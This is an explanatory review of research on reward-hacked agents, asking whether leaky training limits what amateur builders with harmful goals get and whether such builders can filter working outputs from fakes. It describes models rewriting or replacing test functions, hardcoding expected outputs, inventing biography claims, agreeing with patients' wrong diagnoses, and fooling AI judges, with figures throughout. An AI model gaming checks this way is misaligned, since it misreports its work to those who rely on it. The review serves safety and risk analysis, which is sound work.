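# Whether reward-hacked agents remain useful to builders pursuing harmful goals

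## What is a reward-hacked agent, and why does its usefulness matter?

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system earns a high score in training without doing the job its designer wanted the score to measure. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop to pursue a goal. A reward-hacked agent is one that has learned in training to reward hack habitually. To most developers, such an agent is a defective product. But if its developer wants to do harm, the defect might protect other people, and how much it protects them depends on how useful the agent still is.

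Such a person no longer needs a laboratory, because they can use an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review that independent experts write for governments, defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone can download for free. The weights are the parameters that determine what a model generates, and whoever has them can run the model, alter it and train it further, out of sight of the company that made it. According to the same review, people have already retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

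Training material is also easy to find. The company Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public registry of ready-made training tasks. Its technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025) presents the hub as part of a set of tools that make it easier for anyone to train a model on their own tasks. A community guide, *The Ultimate Guide to RL Environments*, counts more than 4,000 shared environments on the largest such catalogue. A builder is anyone who trains an agent for their own purposes. The builders of concern here have harmful goals and, usually, little expertise.

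### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding some of the attempts. The training environment consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use on them, and a way of scoring the results. The builder gives the model a task, such as writing a function that sorts a list. The model makes several attempts, say sixteen, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A checker then decides whether each attempt earns reward, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. The checker may be a program that runs tests or a second language model that grades against a list of criteria. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely, and the process repeats with another task.

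A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

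If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to produce the passing attempts and less likely to produce the failing ones. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

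That formula uses the proxy score, meaning whatever the checker rewards, which can differ from true success, meaning what the builder wanted done. A failed attempt that the checker accepts is a false positive, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the algorithm amplifies it just as it amplifies a correct answer. Some false positives happen by chance, but others have a trigger that the model can learn to produce reliably. Reward hacking depends on these exploitable false positives. On Gupta and Joshi's reading of the literature, they matter more to the outcome of training than the checker's overall error rate does.

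### A coding model that replaces its tests

*Steering RL Training*, an experiment posted on the Alignment Forum, shows the whole process on a harmless task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to solve programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The environment scored each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), and the researchers deliberately left a loophole that let a solution replace this function by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't hint that a solution could replace it.

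Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 attempts per training step, the trick would turn up about once every four steps, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. In every run, hacked solutions outnumbered correct ones within 80 to 100 steps. On the evaluation problems, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Some of the replacement functions checked nothing. Others printed the test cases without comparing them, or checked only the simple examples given in the problem. A run took about three hours on four data-centre chips.

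The researchers planted this loophole, but they think it is close to mistakes that people make. Anyone who defines tests in setup code that runs before the model's code leaves those tests open to overwriting. Reward hacking also occurs outside coding. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reused the puzzle environment and added two others in which the same model reward hacks. In a medical chat, it learns to agree with the patient's own diagnosis, right or wrong, and in a biography task that rewards detail, it adds more details at the expense of accuracy.

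### Why a homemade environment probably has loopholes

Professional environment builders find loopholes hard to avoid. Barber and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer and smaller laboratories, and frontier laboratories. The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking," one founder said. A laboratory researcher complained that useless environments are common because everyone has an AI model throw together a buggy copy of some website. A single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Interviews like these show what people in the trade worry about, but a firm that sells carefully made environments has some interest in encouraging that worry, and audits give firmer numbers.

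In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections and told them to pass each task's checker without doing the work. The models could not see the checker's code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task asks for a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions, and an agent passed by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. A language model separated the hacks from the honest solutions, and the researchers found no errors in its verdicts when they checked the first 49 hackable environments by hand.

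Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied a different test to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. A task counted as hackable if some patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix when Rajan ran both. One attacking model found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one for 57.8%. The higher figure overstates what a model in training could do, because the attacker saw the opening lines of the correct fix. Without them the rate was 32.0%, and it was 10.2% on the strictest count, which includes only differences on inputs described in the bug report. Even after the maintainers of a related collection, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours carefully repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, Rajan's attacker found loopholes in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired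 version.

All these attackers were told to cheat, but agents in ordinary training also exploit loopholes without being told to. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4% before the developers added defences. Careless preparation creates some of the loopholes. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that a badly processed copy of a software project can still contain the later fix, so an agent can find the answer instead of working it out. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train a coding model. Language models reviewed the attempts, with no human labels, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a second set, from another collection, the figure was 5.4%. The developers trained their model to imitate accepted attempts, whereas reinforcement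 learning rewards the same mistake repeatedly. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks could therefore push the rate far above 7%, as it did with Qwen3-4B.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of environments that amateurs made. A free tool called *rlenv_audit* lets people check environments from Prime Intellect's hub before they train on them, but its documentation gives no failure rates. Judging from the professional figures, amateur environments should have a higher rate of loopholes, because an amateur has no paid reviewers, less patience for iteration and perhaps no habit of reading what the agent did. This inference is reasonable but not certain. An amateur may pick a much simpler task than repairing a large software project, and a simple task can have a simple and sound checker. A small model may also never find a loophole that a frontier model finds at once.

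### Two positions

No one seems to have argued in full that loopholes limit what a harmful builder can get, or that they don't, so one has to assemble both arguments from premises that people stated for other purposes.

The cap argument is that shortcut learning limits what unskilled builders can produce. Its main premise comes from practitioners. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns that broken environments make models worse. One of the examples is a coding agent that hardcodes the outputs its tests expect, so the program passes every test but breaks on the first real input. According to this argument, fixing such problems takes skill, and a builder without it mistakes a rising score for progress and trains for longer, which makes the shortcut more reliable. If that is right,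 the best-known tests of open-weight danger are of little use for judging what amateurs could do. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, with the company's most effective internal methods to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do. No published study appears to have trained an agent for a harmful purpose as an amateur would and measured the result.

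Auriel W judges models by the standard of commercial products, but an agent that no company would ship may still be useful to someone who tolerates frequent failure. A builder can also notice a fault without understanding it, because an agent that has learned only to pass its checks will perform poorly on its first real job.

The uplift argument holds that a badly trained agent can still give dangerous help. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Loopholes rarely cover every task in an environment, so a model may pick up some real skill alongside the shortcut. In Rajan's main sample of accepted attempts, even the least favourable combination of reviews faulted only about one in ten. Some shortcuts also do what the builder wants. An agent that looks up a puzzle's solution in an answer file is useful to someone who only wanted the answer, though not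 to a teacher who wanted it to reason. A builder can also filter, by producing many outputs and keeping only those that pass a check. An agent that completes one sudoku in twenty correctly can still supply finished sudokus, because anyone can check a grid in a minute.

These premises have weak points too. Rajan's attempts come from environments that professionals built. A shortcut that earns reward in training may not exist outside it, where the agent has no run_tests() function to replace. Filtering needs a check that the agent cannot fool, and the builder has already failed once to write one.

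### Three meanings of "useful"

The cap argument and the uplift argument can both be right about the same agent, because people use "useful" to mean different things. They may mean that the agent does better than the same model did before training, or better than the builder's alternatives, such as other models, ordinary software, a search engine or a hired expert. Or they may mean that it is good enough to cause serious harm, regardless of how it compares.

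Suppose a downloaded model solves 20 out of 100 puzzles, training in a leaky environment raises this to 30, and a free solver program solves 95. The training improved the agent, but the agent is still useless to anyone who can find the solver. Neither comparison is enough to judge whether an agent could help cause serious harm. A success rate of 20 in 100 may be enough if one success does the damage and failures have no consequences, while even 95 in 100 may be too low if a single mistake in a long chain of steps ruins the attempt.

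The cap argument applies directly only to the comparison with the model before training. A builder who downloaded an open-weight model still has it, and can go back to it if the trained agent turns out worse. Reward hacking can therefore cancel what training would have added, but it cannot leave the builder worse off than with the original model. Loopholes in the training environment don't affect whether the original model is already enough for serious harm, or whether it offers more than the builder could get elsewhere (the question of marginal risk).

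## How much real ability remains after a model learns the shortcut?

Researchers can measure how much a learned shortcut reduces a model's usefulness to a builder. They set up an environment with a known loophole, train a model on the proxy score, and separately measure true success in a way the loophole doesn't affect. Ideally, they compare the trained model with both the untrained model and a copy that had the same training with the loophole closed. If true success improves only when the loophole is closed, the shortcut has cancelled the benefit of training.

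### Qwen3-4B with the loophole closed

The LeetCode experiment comes close to this comparison, using a model that an amateur could easily download. By the end of the December 2025 runs, Qwen3-4B tampered with the tests in about 93% of its answers, but at least 14% of its answers were still correct. Before training, it solved about 12% of the test problems, so it learned to cheat almost every time without getting noticeably worse at programming.

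A builder will want to use the agent on tasks that have no tests to replace. Wong and colleagues measured performance without the loophole in their 2026 version of the experiment, which had 992 training problems, 238 test problems and 400 training steps. They ran the experiment ten times with the problems in different orders, and all ten runs ended in reward hacking. When they disabled the loophole, performance had degraded in the models that discovered the hack.

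The runs with monitors give an idea of how much ability a model loses by learning the shortcut. In one set of runs, a language model judged each answer during training, and the environment penalised answers that looked like hacks. In most of these runs the model hacked anyway, and the average score on the test problems was 12.7%, slightly above the untrained model's. A more capable judge prevented more of the hacking, and the models trained with it averaged 19.4%.

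Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, got similar figures when they trained Qwen3-4B in the same kind of environment. Their hacked model solved 11.5% of the LeetCode test problems without access to the tests. A model trained with a penalty that cut the hacking rate from 79.0% to 18.1% solved 20.1%.

The two teams may have used different test problems, so a difference of about a point between their results means little. Both sets of figures suggest that honest training could have raised Qwen3-4B's score from about 12% to about 20%, and that the shortcut cancelled nearly all of that gain, as the cap argument predicts. The builder still has an agent about as good as the model they downloaded.

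The model gained some skill before hacking became widespread. It solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and, according to Wong and colleagues, about 35% by then. Some of that increase may come from seeing the same problems more than once.

### Invented facts and agreeable diagnoses

The effect on real ability was different when Wong and colleagues gave the same model other shortcuts to learn. In their biography task, the checker extracts the factual claims from a one-paragraph biography and looks for each one in the opening part of the person's Wikipedia article. The score combines the number of claims, the share the article supports, and the quality of the writing. The researchers created the loophole by doubling the weight of the number of claims.

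Before training, the checker could confirm 23% of the model's claims. After 200 steps of training with the normal weights, it could confirm 49%, but only 11% after training with the doubled weight. By this measure, the hacked model did much worse than the untrained one.

But the hacked model also made more than three times as many claims. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average share confirmed gives roughly 1.0 confirmed claim per biography for the untrained model, 2.7 for the cleanly trained one and 1.6 for the hacked one. So the hacked model's biographies contained slightly more confirmed claims than before training, but also about thirteen that the checker rejected. Some of those may be true, because the checker rejects any claim it can't find in its part of the article. Whether these biographies are better or worse than the untrained model's depends on whether the reader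 can pick out the true claims.

In the medical chat, learning the shortcut did almost no damage to the model's ability to answer medical questions. The environment gave full reward for agreeing with a real doctor's answer and half reward for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. Wong and colleagues tested the hacked model on questions in which the patient suggested nothing. Models that a monitor had kept from learning to agree with patients did no better on these questions than the hacked model, and one group did 1.2 points worse. The hacked model did give worse answers when a patient proposed a wrong diagnosis.

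The rewards explain part of the difference. A correct diagnosis always earned twice as much as an agreeable wrong one, so training kept rewarding medical skill. In the LeetCode environment, a hack earned the same reward as a correct program and took less work.

### A collapse on LeetCode

Wu and Tang's main experiments produced a much larger loss. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Neither model had been through this kind of reinforcement learning before. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 attempts per step. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests in one condition but not in the other, and no prompt told them to do so.

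The table gives the results after training. Wu and Tang measured the hack rate on LeetCode problems when the model could rewrite the tests, and they measured the other scores with the tests protected. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming exercises not used in training.

| Model | Tests during training | Hack rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
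| Phi-4-mini | protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | rewritable | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | protected | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | rewritable | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |

Phi-4-mini's fall to 1.2% is the best evidence for the cap argument. Wu and Tang compared the hacked models with cleanly trained ones, not untrained ones, but 1.2% is so low that the untrained Phi-4-mini would very probably have scored higher. If so, leaky training made the builder's model worse at solving LeetCode problems.

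However, the environment made cheating unusually easy. Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models write access to the tests, and they note that production systems typically aren't set up this way. An amateur could grant the same access by mistake, but the result shows what happens when one trick passes every task in the environment, which is close to the worst case for the builder.

### Lost ability and unused ability

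A score of 1.2% could mean that training destroyed the model's ability to solve LeetCode problems, or that the model still has the ability but no longer uses it. If the ability survives, it may reappear in situations that don't trigger the habit of cheating.

The other columns of the table show that the hacked Phi-4-mini did not lose programming skill in general. It still solved more than half of the HumanEval exercises. It scored 84% as high as the cleanly trained version on HumanEval and 92% as high on MBPP, but only 8% as high on LeetCode.

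One explanation is that LeetCode problems trigger the habit. In training, the quality of the solution made no difference once the model had replaced the tests, so the model may have learned to write any plausible filler for problems in that format. Another explanation is that LeetCode problems are harder, and training damaged the more demanding skills while sparing the basic ones. Wu and Tang scored only one answer per problem, and the results fit both explanations. Sampling many answers to each problem would help distinguish them, because a skill that the model still has but seldom uses should appear occasionally.

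Wu and Tang also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. The patterns that correspond to shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated were almost identical, which suggests that training changed how the models behave more than how they represent these ideas. None of the three patterns measures programming skill, so the comparison provides little evidence about that ability.

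The medical chat is the clearest case of unused ability, because removing the patient's suggestion was enough to restore normal answers. The biography result is harder to interpret because the test measures only what the model writes. A model that invents dates to fill a paragraph may well still be able to give the correct ones.

A hacked agent may lack the ability to do its training task or have the ability but not use it. The difference hardly matters at first to a builder who uses the agent on the same kind of task, because the output is bad either way. It matters more to someone judging how dangerous the agent is, because a low score on the training task is weak evidence that the agent can't do related work.

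### When models fail to find the loophole

The experiments described so far all ended in reward hacking, but a loophole doesn't always lead to it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around a game in which the player has to reach a target by using each of a few numbers once. With 3, 5 and 10 and a target of 25, for example, 3 × 5 + 10 works. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers know the original puzzle, so they can check exactly whether the model solved it.

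Eight open-weight models trained on 4,000 puzzles, going through the set five times. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole in the environment. The other six got better at the game and never came to use the loophole regularly, so their training worked as a builder would want.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60% of puzzles in the final evaluation by writing an expression it could compute and then changing the target to match. It still did arithmetic, but the answers were useless to anyone who needed the original target.

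Khalifa and colleagues got different results when they added a common preparatory step. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the models to imitate 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but with this step added, it cheated on 96% of puzzles. An amateur who copies a stronger model's solutions and filters them with a checker that misses cheats would run the same risk.

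Even then, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and Qwen3-4B's hack rate stayed below 20%, although the same model cheats in most of its answers on LeetCode. A model's tendency to hack therefore depends heavily on the environment, so its hack rate in one environment is a poor guide to its rate in another.

When models did learn to hack, true success stopped improving in some and fell in others. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that cheating competes with honest solving and displaces it. The models that stalled fit the weaker form of the cap argument, in which the shortcut stops further progress, while those that got worse fit the stronger form, in which training also removes skill the model already had.

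### Weak tests that did no measurable harm

Many checkers can't be rewritten but are still flawed because they test too little. Zhang (2026) studied this more ordinary flaw in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. MBPP provides about three tests for each exercise, and some wrong programs pass them. MBPP+ later added about a hundred more per exercise. Zhang trained two groups of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct copies on the same 250 exercises, rewarding one group with the original tests and the other with the additional tests. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then used the additional tests to compare the groups on new exercises. The main analysis had been registered in advance.

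The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. On the new exercises, the group trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups scored higher than the untrained model. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within 1.5 points, the largest loss Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Zhang examined all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% contained genuine bugs, so the inflated score came partly from rewarding real mistakes. But the model didn't learn to make more of them. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the rate of false positives was about the same at the start of training as later. It had not grown when Zhang ran the training for twice as long.

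The weak tests produced false positives but not a reward-hacked agent that could produce them at will, likely because the mistakes had little in common. In the largest group of false positives, Zhang found that all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next, so training has no general trick to reinforce. In the LeetCode environment, by contrast, replacing run_tests() works on every problem.

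How much ability remains matters a great deal for the cap argument. If an amateur's environment has one loophole that works on every task, the agent may learn little else. If its tests have many small gaps instead, the agent may be nearly as good as one trained carefully, with a training score several points too high. The audits of professional environments found both kinds of flaw, but nobody knows the mix in amateur ones.

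Zhang's result is limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short exercises. Zhang cites other studies in which exploitation grew during training, so a larger model with more time might find a pattern that these models missed. In an exploratory analysis, the main model improved less on new exercises whose original tests were weak, but this did not replicate cleanly in the other two models.

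### Are shortcuts worse on hard tasks?

A builder trains a model to improve at tasks it can't yet do well enough. If the model hacks mostly on the tasks that are hard for it, the shortcut prevents progress where the builder most wants it.

There is reason to expect this because the training algorithm reinforces a hack most when the honest attempts at the same task fail. If one of 16 attempts is a hack that passes and the rest are honest attempts that fail, the hack's advantage is about +3.9. That drops to +0.9 if eight of the honest attempts also pass, and to zero if all 15 do.

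Wong and colleagues tested whether problem difficulty affects reward hacking, using three sets of 992 LeetCode problems each. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. All ten runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. With so few runs, that difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). The evidence for a difference in timing is stronger, with hacking starting about 70 steps later on average on the easy set (p < 0.001). Among runs that hacked, those on the easy set also scored about 4 points higher on the common test problems. Doubling the training to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

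Wu and Tang found the same tendency developing over time. In the first ten steps, their models often tried to replace the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests they wrote. For the next fifteen steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did.

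Easier problems differ from hard ones in more than success rate, so Wu and Tang ran a further test. They kept the easier problems but limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to hacking. This is good evidence that the models turn to hacking because honest reward is scarce.

These experiments compare whole training runs. They show that models are more likely to learn to cheat when the problems are hard, but they don't show that a model that has learned to cheat does so only on hard problems. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, which hints that some models do cheat selectively. The hacked Qwen3-4B, however, replaced the tests even on problems it had solved, so its cheating had spread to problems where it gained nothing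 by cheating.

For a builder, the practical loss still falls mostly on hard tasks. If the model solves a problem and also attaches an unnecessary fake test, the program is still correct. But when a problem is beyond the model's original ability, the builder gets only the fake test. A builder is more likely to succeed in making a model reliable at something it already did half the time than in getting it to do something new.

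### A capable model that cheats

The hacked models above are small and were weak to begin with, but a measurement from June 2026 suggests that frequent cheating does not imply incompetence. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

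The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest because much of the measured performance depended on runs with cheating.

Even the lowest estimate is longer than a working day, and it counts cheating runs as failures even when the model could have succeeded honestly. The middle estimate discards those runs, which may make it too high, because if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded tasks are ones it would have failed. The problem of telling lost ability from unused ability therefore also arises with frontier models, where it affects the estimate far more than it does for a small model on LeetCode.

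OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol with far more computing power, better environments and more expertise than the amateur builders of concern here have. Still, it shows that a model can cheat often and be highly capable, so we can't judge a model's ability from its cheating alone. The ability of an amateur's agent depends largely on how capable the downloaded model was before they began training it.

### From small models to an amateur's agent

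The training experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family. A builder can download much larger models, which could be either more or less prone to cheating. A larger model solves more tasks honestly, so a shortcut adds less reward in training, but it may also be better at finding loopholes. Among the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on contaminated solutions, the larger ones generally cheated more, although Llama-3.1-8B was an exception.

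The model family matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get reinforcement learning to produce hacking at all. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless a prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry the habit from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models carried it over much more easily when trained on examples of hacking. A builder who starts from gpt-oss might therefore get a model that cheats more thoroughly than the Qwen results suggest.

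In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B learned to hack quickly when a single trick worked on every problem. The result is reliable for that environment, and another user of the code says that it replicates in a comment on Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a funding page for the project. But EleutherAI's difficulty suggests that cheating may be harder to learn in an environment with many different loopholes, even if that environment has more flaws in total.

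The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of long tasks. In all of these training experiments, the model wrote a short program, a paragraph or a reply. The agents that worry people most would use tools over many steps, and a checker might look only at the final state of a computer or website. Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026, found no training studies of the checkers that score such tasks. Longer tasks could support the cap argument, because honest success is rarer at first and there are more places to cheat. They could also support the uplift argument, because an agent may have to do a lot of real work before it can take a shortcut.

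## Can a builder cheaply separate working outputs from fake ones?

According to the uplift argument, an unreliable agent can still be useful if the builder filters its outputs. Filtering works only as well as the builder can tell successes from failures.

Suppose an agent writes programs that sort lists, and 5% of them work. The builder runs a check that accepts 90% of the working programs and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 work, and the check accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 47 or 48 of the 950 failures, so a program that passes has only about a 49% chance of working. The general formula is:

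share of accepted outputs that work = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of all outputs that work, a is the share of working outputs the check accepts, and b is the share of failures it accepts. If b falls from 5% to 0.1%, the check accepts about one failure instead of 47 or 48, and the share of accepted outputs that work rises to 98%.

Failures outnumber successes nineteen to one in this example, so b matters far more than a. If b were 0.1% and the check accepted only 45% of the working programs, 96% of the programs it accepted would still be working ones. The builder would need about 44 attempts for each working program accepted, instead of 22, which is a small burden when the agent runs on the builder's own computer.

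The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a program works are 1 to 19. The check multiplies them by a ÷ b, which is 18 when a is 90% and b is 5%, so the odds become 18 to 19. A second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the share that works to about 94%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent.

### Reusing the training checker

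The builder already has the checker used in training, but it is a poor filter for a hacked agent's outputs. Training rewarded the agent for fakes that this checker accepts, so b, the share of fakes that pass, has risen towards 100%. The ratio a ÷ b is then close to 1, so passing the check barely changes the odds that an output works.

In the LeetCode figures, 14% of answers are correct and 79% are fakes. The replaceable test function would pass both groups, so about 15% of the answers it passes would work, ignoring the remaining 7% of answers. Without any filter, about 14% would work.

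AI judges fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model against a judge that tended to approve answers with a reasoning-style opening, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The judges accepted these fakes, but a person would reject them at a glance.

So the builder needs a check whose mistakes the agent hasn't learned to exploit. On LeetCode problems, a protected copy of the tests would expose most of the fake solutions, once the builder noticed that something was wrong.

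The same outputs can fool two different checkers. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The models' outputs also fooled a separate judge that the researchers used to measure quality, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Asking a language model to write new tests is also unreliable. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair coding environments were defective and rejected the correct fix. A builder who filtered outputs with such tests would discard working ones.

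### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* why a weak model can't match a strong one by retrying until an answer passes a check, as many researchers had hoped, when the check has false positives. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct. The share of accepted outputs that work therefore caps the weak model's accuracy, and no amount of computing power can raise that cap.

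One study used HumanEval's original tests to check programs and a much larger set of tests to decide whether they really worked. Most models wrote at least 200 solutions to each exercise. In one exercise, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, a faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models produced so many false positives that even unlimited attempts could not bring them up to the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

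Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how fast a model approaches the ceiling. It applies when someone makes N independent attempts at a task and picks one of the accepted outputs at random:

chance of picking a working output = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The chance that the check accepts an attempt, whether or not the attempt works, is s = pa + (1 − p)b. For the sorting agent with b at 5%, ten attempts give a 30% chance of picking a working program. A check that never accepted failures would give 37%, so false positives make little difference at first. After 50 attempts the chances are 48% and 90%, and further attempts add almost nothing to the 48%.

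Difficulty also varies from task to task, and a filter can't find a correct answer that the agent never produces. Iyengar looked at 128 competition maths problems on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Filtering therefore helps least on hard tasks, where a learned shortcut also does the builder the most harm.

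The two studies measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether strong or weak models fool tests more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing answers from weaker models are more likely to be wrong. Iyengar measured b, the share of wrong answers that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but tests catch a smaller share of them. If Vicuna solved 10% of the exercises and GPT-4o solved 85%, and every correct answer passed, about 12% of Vicuna's passing answers would be wrong, compared with about 5% of GPT-4o's. A hacked agent can have both problems, giving few correct answers and producing fakes that pass easily.

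The average value of b can also differ greatly from its value on particular tasks. In Zhang's training runs with the weak MBPP tests, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts were false positives on exercises that an earlier audit had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the others. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so rerunning it doesn't help. A builder who tries the filter on a few easy tasks may judge the ceiling on the rest much too favourably.

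How much the ceiling matters depends on how far a false positive sets the builder back. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing power. Models solve the easy exercises in the first few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard exercises, where passes are more often false. A builder who can delete a bad program and try again loses almost nothing and has little reason to stop early, unlike one who spends money or takes a risk on each accepted output.

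### AI models as judges

Many tasks have no tests to run, and a builder who can't judge the outputs may ask a language model to do it. These judges usually err towards accepting answers. Iyengar used verdicts from eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

Written proofs are even harder for judges to assess. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a test on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Each solution received 16 votes, and the rejection threshold was set to keep about 95% of valid solutions. Some valid solutions in the calibration set had received 16 votes for rejection, so no score was high enough to reject anything, and all 58 invalid solutions passed. Another method had the model propose specific errors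 and then vote on whether each was serious. It caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones.

The table applies such error rates to an agent whose outputs work 5% of the time. The last column comes from the filtering formula.

| Check | Working outputs accepted (a) | Failures accepted (b) | Share of accepted outputs that work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight AI judges, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 9% | Iyengar |
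| Majority of nine such verdicts | 95.5% | 53.4% | 9% | Iyengar |
| AI verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 12% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Votes on specific errors, Putnam | 96.0% | 22.4% | 18% | *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model for maths | 60.8% | 2.0% | 62% | Gupta and Joshi |

The scoring model is by far the best filter in the table, even though it rejects two in five correct answers. Its lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers made the wrong answers in its test by corrupting correct ones, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot. The other rates come from different problems and models. Newer judges may do better, but they could also do worse on a hacked agent's outputs, especially if the agent trained against a similar judge.

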